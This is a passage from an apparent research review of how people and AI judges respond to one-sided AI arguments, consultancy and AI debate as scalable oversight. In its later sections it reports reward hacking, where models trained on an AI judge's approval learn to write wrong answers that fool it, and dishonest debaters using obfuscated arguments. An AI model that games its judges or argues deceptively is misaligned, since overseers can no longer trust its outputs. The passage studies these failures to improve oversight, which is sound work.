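The harm from misreading a steelman depends on how much weight readers give to what they take to be the model's view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured that weight with 192 people and GPT-3.5. Each person answered four hard two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time, but not always. They had asked the model every question beforehand, and chose each person's four so that its direct answer, which they call its guess, was right on exactly three.

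Participants first gave an answer and a probability on their own. Half of them then read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and answered again. Each question took about seven minutes.

The probability that people gave to the model's guess rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always copying it. The model's guess was wrong on one question per person (192 in all), and people got 72 of those right (37.5%). This implies they were right on about 82% of the questions where the guess was right. They rejected the guess more often when it was wrong, but they also rejected too many right guesses to match the model's accuracy. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so rejecting its original guess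 took no skill.

More time and outside sources did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning on each of 48 questions, then spent around 20 minutes on web research. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Freelancers with the list were right on 73% of the questions and those without it on 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Advice to "check the claims yourself" is therefore a weak safeguard for anyone who already expects the model to be right.

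In both studies the model gave its own answer, so they don't show how people treat a case for a side the model was told to argue. But a reader who doesn't know the side was assigned has no obvious reason to treat the case differently from the model's own answer.

### Giving readers both cases

One possible remedy is to add a second steelman for the other side. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the version of ChatGPT available in the summer of 2023. Eighty people judged whether claims were true or false, each with only one kind of help. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. One group read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and another read two short texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's verdict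 was right on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| A case for each side | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT did worse than people who had no help. Showing both cases removed this harm, but it also removed much of the benefit of a right explanation. Accuracy rose 21 points on claims where ChatGPT was wrong and fell 14 points where it was right. As with the hospital critics, whether showing both cases helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Here it helps only when the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. That threshold is rough, since each group had only 16 people and each person judged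 about four claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

People who saw both cases mostly went with whichever seemed stronger. One wrote that the supporting text "seems like it's trying too hard" to make the claim true. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both texts supported the same verdict, because ChatGPT had been unable or unwilling to argue for the wrong one. Users lose this clue when a model can argue fluently for either side. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the wrong verdict by getting a fact wrong. For example, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by stating that he did, although he ranked fifth.

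Recchia and colleagues later tested the same remedy in a condition that showed people both arguments. These participants moved less toward the model's guess. The average shift would take someone who starts at 53% to about 77%, compared with 85% without the arguments. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, they were more accurate on questions where the guess was wrong, but this time they were not clearly less accurate where it was right. One likely reason is that they could still ask the model for its own answer, which people in the earlier experiment did not see next to the two arguments. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

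Their probabilities got worse, however. The Brier score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. These scores are probably double the usual ones because they add up the squared errors for both options. On the usual scale, even someone who always claimed 99% confidence and was right 73% of the time would score only 0.26. The researchers think people who had not read the arguments did better because they trusted the model more, and the model was right three times out of four. Reading a case for each side made people less sure of the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. With a less reliable model, the same doubt could have improved their scores.

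### An AI devil's advocate in a group

Groups add social pressure, which devil's advocates are supposed to relieve. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group did two tasks, choosing a candidate for promotion in one and a contractor in the other. The instructions nudged the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bold one. In one task, GPT-4o joined the chat and questioned the emerging consensus after every eight messages.

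With the AI present, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained more than seniors. Neither psychological safety (the sense that one can disagree without being punished) nor reported mental effort changed reliably.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 people in 24 groups. In half the groups, the AI only produced counterarguments. In the other half, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own so that nobody could tell which objections came from the junior member.

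The larger study is probably not separate evidence on the effect of counterarguments alone. The juniors' psychological safety in that condition has exactly the same average and spread as in the 2025 paper (4.08 and 2.15), so the larger study most likely includes the earlier groups. It adds that juniors felt less marginalized when the AI argued against the majority. They also rated the discussion as more diverse, but that difference was not reliable. They did not send more messages, so the improvement in balance appears only in how they felt about the discussion.

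The relay was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less psychologically safe with it, averaging 3.17 compared with 4.25 with no AI. They also felt more marginalized and less satisfied. They typed somewhat more, though this increase was not significant under a stricter statistical test. Interviews suggest that seniors brushed off the objections because they seemed to come from an AI ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and that juniors watched the group dismiss their own views. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

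The seniors treated a sincere objection as machine output and gave it too little weight. The worry about steelmen is the reverse, that readers will mistake an assigned argument for a sincere one and give it too much weight. Hiding where a text comes from can lead to either mistake.

Neither paper shows that the groups decided better. The options had no right answer, the participants gave no probabilities, and in the larger study about 80% of the final decisions still matched what the seniors preferred. A group can be more satisfied with a discussion even when it makes the same choice. Researchers would need to give such groups questions with known answers to find out whether the counterarguments improve judgment.

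### What developers tell models to add

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the 9 November system prompt for one of the company's current models. Under this prompt, when a user asks Claude to argue for a position, Claude should give the strongest arguments that supporters would offer and should not assume that the user wants to know what Claude itself thinks. It should present the text as the case others would make and end with opposing perspectives or factual disputes, even when it agrees with the position. It may decline only for very extreme positions, such as those that endanger children. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, has the same wording. Under the November prompt, if a user asks for a critique or defense of a politician or party, Claude should also answer fully and then give the other side's strongest arguments in a few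 sentences.

The practice of adding other views goes back at least to Claude 3. Willison (2024), in *7th March 2024*, quotes that model's system prompt, which instructed it to help express views held by many people, even if it disagreed with them, and then to discuss broader perspectives. The quoted passage has no instruction to add a label.

Some readers may see a one-sided case without the label or the opposing views. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build products. Unless training has given the model the same habit, a company that wants a one-sided assistant can leave out both the label and the opposing views. Anyone who copies a steelman can also delete the last paragraph before sharing it.

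The argument for a label rests on honesty. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, accepts playing devil's advocate as an exception to a strict rule against lying, and borrows Anthropic's term for it, "performative assertions". The exception makes sense when readers know the case is a performance. If the instruction is hidden or the text has been copied elsewhere, they don't know, and a one-sentence label would tell them. The robot experiment suggests that a label's effect may be small, but adding one doesn't weaken the case.

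There is stronger evidence for showing readers opposing views. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, participants learned that the model might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the rebuttal was a whole conversation about specific false claims, so a general closing paragraph will probably do less.

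Users can reasonably object that opposing views dilute what they asked for. A student preparing for a debate, or an economist who expects no cut and wants to know what the other camp would say, has asked for one side because they already have the other. If the model ends with a rebuttal, the text may no longer be the strongest version of the position. Anthropic's rule also applies to positions that the evidence strongly supports, where a closing list of objections could make a settled question look open. Similarly, giving people a case for each side lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT's verdict had been right.

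Opposing views are most useful when the reader has seen no other side, and when the assigned position is probably wrong. For questions that events will settle, a label and the model's own estimate might improve calibration more, in fewer words. The model could write, "This is the case for a cut. I estimate a 15% chance of one." This tells readers which side the model would have taken, so they don't have to infer it from the steelman. The model would have to make the estimate before writing the case, because writing the case can shift the estimate. Disputes about values have no such number, and Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics. In those disputes, a few sentences from the other side may be the best substitute.

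## Judges who hear one side or both

Debaters respond to each other, unlike the two texts in the experiments where people read a case for each side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than the people or models supervising them. They hoped that a judge who could not work out the right answer alone could still tell which of two opponents was defending it.

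### Why an opponent should help a weaker judge

The game they proposed is simple.

1. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave more true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one agent argues for a rate cut by falsely stating that the bank has cut at this meeting every year since 2010. The judge doesn't know the record, but the other agent can refute the claim by naming one year without a cut. If nearly every lie has a flaw like this and an able opponent can find it, agents that train against each other should learn that honesty is the winning strategy.

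The judge also has less to check than in a full review of the arguments. The possible claims, objections and replies form a huge tree, but the judge sees only one path through it, because each agent attacks where it thinks its opponent is weakest. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are among the first $2^{20}$ numbers, roughly a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count all the primes. The agent must also state a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The agent then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test.

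In general, let $H(q, x, y)$ be 1 if the judge sides with the first agent on question $q$ after its statement $x$ and the opponent's reply $y$. The first agent can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if it has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With enough turns, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play and a judge who never makes a mistake on the last step.

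Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. Neither agent could fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate is useless if the agents can lie about the evidence they reveal.

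Under the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so no agent has to lie. In the experiments, researchers assign one debater a wrong answer to defend, to see whether the right answer wins. A steelman prompt also assigns a side, so it is closer to the experiments than to the proposal.

The central claim can fail in at least two ways. People may believe whatever fits their existing views, a problem that Irving and colleagues discuss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the other, known as the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a complicated argument with an error somewhere in it, and the opponent can only guess where, which makes the lie easier to tell than to refute. The judge can't rely on the debaters' confidence either, because both sides usually expect to win.

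### Consultancy, the laboratory version of a steelman

To test whether the opponent makes a difference, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced a comparison without one, called consultancy. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, and the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong in half of the sessions. A steelman is close to a consultancy in which the judge asks no questions.

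Let $r$ be how often the judge ends up agreeing with a consultant who is right, and $w$ how often the judge ends up agreeing with one who is wrong. Because each kind makes up half of the sessions, the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{r + (1 - w)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - w}{2}.$$

A judge who always trusts the consultant and one who never does are both right half the time. Accuracy depends only on the difference between $r$ and $w$, which measures how well the judge tells good cases from bad ones. The level of trust still affects calibration, because a judge who believes every consultant will be confident every time but wrong half the time.

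This makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. An adviser that argues for the answer it believes will usually be right more than half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) leaves out forced advocacy for false answers to get a cleaner comparison. The standard version of consultancy is still the relevant one for readers of steelmen, because they also read a case for a side that somebody picked without knowing the answer.

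### Why the early experiments disagreed

In two early experiments, human debaters argued over questions about short stories, and debate did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used the same kind of question and found that debate did improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts three explanations that study offered for the difference: its debates were longer, its judges could ask questions, and its judges could not read the story at all, whereas the earlier judges had seen it for a limited time.

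Later work with AI debaters gives little support to the first two explanations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that extra rounds of debate did not help AI judges. That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation.

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. The researchers limited the transcript to 900 words whether one model argued or two, so debate did not give the judge more to read. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy with GPT-4 Turbo, and 88% after debate. They were also better calibrated after debate, and if anything underconfident. After ordinary debates, they made 65% of their judgments with at least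 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. AI judges who read the same transcripts were overconfident.

The same study varied how persuasive the models were, mainly by having them write several drafts and selecting the one an AI judge would find most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. A user who asks for a more convincing steelman may be asking for the same kind of selection, without an opposing argument selected in the same way.

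Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the results depend on hiding the source text from the judge. AI judges heard arguments from Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. When the source text was hidden, debate also beat answering without help for all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the text worked better still. On mathematics, science and logic questions with nothing hidden, debate was little or no better than the judge's own answer, and it reduced accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

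A debate therefore seems to help most when the debaters can show the judge new facts. A judge who has never seen the minutes of the bank's meetings can learn a lot from two advocates who quote them accurately, but one who has already read them might gain little.

Kenton and colleagues also analyzed separately the sessions in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. The consultant was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text. The judge found it equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding an opponent helped the judge a lot when the consultant was wrong and hurt somewhat when it was right, the same trade-off as with the hospital critics. On the hidden-text questions, the judge was more accurate overall without the opponent because the consultant was so rarely wrong.

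### What one-sided cases did to people's probabilities

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how a one-sided case affects human calibration. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking germs in the air. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

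| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |

Both groups initially scored slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. After consultancy, the score was as bad as that of someone who is right 60% of the time but claims 91% confidence in every answer. Accuracy had hardly changed, so almost all of the decline came from people's confidence in their answers, including the wrong ones.

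The published counts show how this happened.

| First answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

The consultant's one-sided case raised the share of people who agreed with it from 62% to 84% (22 points) when it was right and from 39% to 63% (24 points) when it was wrong. When the consultant opposed people's first answer, as a devil's advocate does, 60% of them switched, and their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. The 60% switch rate in the table is evidence against Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that disagreement often triggered resistance.

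Mainstream participants lost 7.5 points of accuracy after consultancy, while skeptics gained 5. After debate, both groups gained about 7 points. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that people with mainstream views are easier to mislead.

The comparison between consultancy and debate is weakened by the fact that everyone did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 people for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people did not start the debates with noticeably better answers, but they had practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, which could explain some of the improvement after debate. Selection and practice cannot explain the harm from consultancy, because it appears in the full group's scores before and after those sessions.

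Other features of the study may have made that harm larger than an honest steelman would cause. The consultant's instructions included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and its sources included misinformation. Some people also rated their confidence below 50% for an answer they had just chosen from two options, so not everyone treated the 0-to-100 scale as a probability. That affects the level of the Brier scores more than the direction of their change.

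Recchia's group found that people gave worse probabilities after reading a case for each side than after reading a model's own answer, which was usually right. But in this study, the alternative to reading both sides was an advocate that was right only about half the time.

### The same test with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and many AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. The questions came from ten scientific topics that most people know little about. Each person judged only one session, which avoids the practice effect in the earlier study.

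One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The right answer was that the United States limited an existing market by banning such flights, and the wrong one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. The debater defending the right answer pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. The debater defending the wrong one had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

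| | People | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57% → 73% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58% → 68% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |

After consultancy, people were much more confident but no more accurate, and the gap between their average confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 25 points. Debate also raised confidence, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap shrank from 17 to 10 points. Because 0 on the confidence scale meant "not at all confident", the changes in the gap are more meaningful than its size. Carro and colleagues report no Brier scores.

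The debate group started well below 50% accuracy, so even random switching would have improved its score. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, the group's 23 changes would have raised accuracy by about 4 points instead of 16. The gap between the two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, is also small enough that it could be chance. The stronger evidence is that the debate group abandoned so few right answers.

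People who started with a mistaken general belief about the topic gained the most from debate. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among those whose general belief was right rose from 62% to 70%. However, the first group had more room to improve, and neither change is statistically significant on its own. In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which could be due to guessing, so it is unclear whether what people learn from a debate carries over to other questions.

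People who were more confident after judging a debate were right more often. In the single-judge and human discussion groups, 61.3% of people who judged a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

Carro and colleagues then formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people. The gain from before to after the debate was 19.4 points with or without weighting. Voting can also lower accuracy when the individuals are usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 43% of the time. Discussion was less useful than voting, because in groups that talked after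 the debate, average confidence rose from 66% to 71% while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

### AI judges

Results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows models that answered without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
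| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for the small Gemma model were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a statistically significant drop in accuracy after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Unlike people, it became slightly less confident after both.

The paper's title sharply contrasts humans with weaker AI models, but the two groups started at very different levels of accuracy. Most of the models already answered most questions correctly, and all except Gemma ended far above the human judges. A debate could therefore lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which matches the results of the experiments with hidden texts.

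The researchers instructed AI judges to hold a right or a wrong belief about the general topic, so that some would start out wrong, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.0% → 75.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| Wrong | 11.0% → 21.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Consultancy moved both groups toward 50%, as expected if the model partly followed a consultant who was right half the time. After debate, the model mostly kept the belief it had been given. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the wrong belief, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. What these numbers measure is unclear, because a model that keeps a wrong belief may just be obeying the instruction to hold it.

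The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right general belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. With seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Yet before the discussion, minority judges with the right belief had on average been slightly more confident than those with the wrong one. This is weak evidence that wrong positions can be more persuasive when all the judges are copies of the same model, contrary to the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges instead moved toward the right answer more often than away from it.

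The evidence for this is weak. Once the researchers allowed for confidence, the difference in the three-judge panels could have been due to chance, and the models may have been less likely to change wrong beliefs than right ones. The diverse panels had both different personas and different models, so it isn't clear which helped. The evidence is stronger that judges tended to conform to the majority, and that requiring identical panels to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

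### Does the second side add evidence or lower trust?

In both human studies, people were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The opponent may have given them information they needed, and may also have made them wary of both advocates, so that they stayed closer to their first answers. Which explanation is right matters for how to present a steelman, because a warning label might be enough to lower trust, but only a second case or a fact check can add evidence.

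Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough test. The relevant consultancy sessions are those in which people heard only the case against their first answer. The debate figures below come from the published accuracies and switching rates.

| First answer | Switched after hearing only the opposing case | Switched after hearing both |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 75% | 45% |
| Right | 51% | 15% |

When given both sides, people switched answers less often, whether or not they should have. Lower trust would have this effect, but the case for their first answer may also have given them reasons to keep it. If the second side added useful evidence, the gap between the two rows should also widen in a way that greater reluctance to switch can't explain.

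A model from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory, separates these effects. It treats each person as switching when the opposing case feels strong enough to pass a certain bar. Lower trust raises the bar. Better evidence makes cases for right answers feel stronger relative to cases for wrong ones. The usual measure of that separation is

$$d' = z(\text{switched from wrong}) - z(\text{switched from right}),$$

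where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It is 0.65 for people who heard only the opposing case and 0.90 for those who heard both. If only the bar had risen, accuracy after debate would have been about 66%. It was 70.1%, up from 63.2%, so reluctance to switch could account for almost half of the improvement.

The rise from 0.65 to 0.90 is small enough to be chance, and selecting more thoughtful judges for the debates could also have caused it. The data clearly show that people are harder to sway when they hear both sides, but only weakly suggest that they get better at telling which side is right. The experiments by Koriat's group also left it unclear whether discrimination had improved.

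Other findings also suggest that judges do better when they see the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong incentive to reveal. Khan and colleagues also varied what the models could show an AI judge. In both consultancy and debate, the judge was least accurate when it read arguments without quotations, more accurate with arguments and quotations together, and most accurate with quotations alone. The quotations, which were checked, helped the side that was right, but the persuasive prose mostly helped the side that was wrong.

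In all of these experiments, the debater defending the wrong answer may also have argued poorly. Khan and colleagues note that models trained to be honest tend to argue badly for wrong answers, and an earlier study by Carro's group found that debaters are more persuasive when they defend what they believe. Some of the apparent benefit of hearing a second side could therefore come from models arguing well for answers they believe and badly for ones they don't. That part of the benefit would shrink with a model that argues equally well for any answer.

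A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of five versions of the same material. Each person would give a probability before and after reading, and the first argument would support a wrong answer half the time.

| What people read | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One case | The pull of a one-sided text |
| The same case with a note that a coin toss chose the side | Lower trust without any new evidence |
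| The same case and a rebuttal that raises doubts but contains no new facts | Lower trust from having an opponent |
| The same case and an opposing case with checked facts | Both effects together |
| The checked facts from both cases in a neutral list | Evidence without advocates |

The texts should be equally long, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, so that people aren't just responding to the amount of reading. The researchers should report calibration and discrimination separately, along with how often people abandoned right and wrong answers. If the coin-toss note improves the Brier score as much as the opposing case does, and discrimination stays the same, the second side works by lowering trust, and a label could replace it. The experiment with the robot speaker gives some reason to doubt that the note will work as well, since viewers mostly ignored being told that the robot's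 position had been assigned. If discrimination improves only when people see the checked facts, the opposing case helps because of its content. Results from the neutral list would then show whether those facts need to be presented as an argument.

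## Opposing arguments as a training signal

In the experiments so far, a judge who fell for a bad argument got one question wrong. The mistake has wider effects when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because training makes the model write more of whatever the judge accepted. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), on tasks that no program can grade, such as summarizing a long document. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that the original debate proposal was also a training method, though many readers think of debate as a way to question finished models.

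### Why the arguer gains from misleading the judge

Suppose a model's answers are right a share $a$ of the time, and a judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the model earns one point for each accepted answer, its average reward is

$$a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

The model can increase its reward by being right more often, which raises $a$, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$. With $a = 0.6$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the reward is 0.66. It would rise to 0.72 if the model got ten more answers right in every hundred, and to 0.74 if the model instead made its wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept half of them. Training favors whichever change is easier to learn. When a model exploits the judge's errors, researchers call it reward hacking.

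In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. The reward was an AI judge's probability that the answer was right. The table shows results for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 training steps. AUROC measures how well each judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training.

| Judge | AUROC before training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
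|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The strongest judge accepted one wrong solution in which a larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31, not 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the smallest model ended at 32%, so the steep falls in the table come from the judges rather than from training itself.

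Wang had calibrated the judges' probabilities on answers from the untrained models, but the judges were still fooled because the models then learned to write different answers. Being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones seems to have helped the judges more. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges with a higher AUROC at the start were fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69), although the judges also differed in size and developer.

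Selecting answers can have the same effect as training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), selecting from up to 20 attempts for the judge's approval made the answers win more often but lowered their accuracy. When a critic was added, the same selection raised accuracy. The experiment covered only ten coding questions.

A critic helps by pointing out flaws that the judge would have missed. But if training rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects an answer, the critic also has an incentive to mislead the judge, because the reward is the same whether the rejected answer was right or wrong.

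### When a critic improves the verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate, but does not train any model on those verdicts. One model wrote an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model stated whether it agreed with the answer, then argued for that view. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded with hidden tests, and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match the correct grid exactly.

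The researchers scored verdicts with a measure called macro-F1. For one class of answers, such as the wrong ones,

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m + e},$$

where $h$ is the number the judge correctly put in that class, $m$ the number it missed and $e$ the number it put there by mistake. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for right and wrong answers. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44. This matters because, as *When does debate help a weak judge* explains, hearing one side makes judges more likely to agree with it, and accuracy can hide the direction of their mistakes.

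The table gives the gain over consultancy, in which the judge heard only the defense. The critic's rates come from the published error counts. The last column is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code on an example.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Critic objected to wrong answers | Critic objected to right answers | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
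|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 73% | 5% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78% | 1% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 49% | 3% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 47% | 4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 63% | 16% | 67% → 53% |

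The researchers conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says.

The first condition explains why similar critics had different effects. When Qwen3.5-35B saw only the answer, it rejected about 36% of the wrong programs, and its critic objected to twice as many. gpt-oss-20b rejected about 60% without help, more than the 47% its critic objected to, so the critic could add little. Claude Opus 4.5 instead rejected about a third of the right answers on its own, but accepted nearly all of them after reading the critic's opening statement. A devil's advocate could not have helped in this way, because it objects to every answer.

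The second condition failed when judges summarized the critic's argument instead of checking it. gpt-oss-20b did its own checking for 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only an answer, but for 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge replied that the code treated zero as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In another case, a critic argued that a program accepted impossible inputs. Qwen3.5-35B worked through an example that neither debater had used and correctly rejected the program.

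The study can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairings and both conditions fail in the same two. The figures for checking come from another model's ratings of the transcripts, which no human verified. The size of the gain depends on how well the judge does without a critic. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the judge with a copy of the debater cut it to 3.3, and making both changes left 1.9 points, which could be chance. The gain shrank because the judge did better after consultancy, while its verdicts after debate were about equally good in every version.

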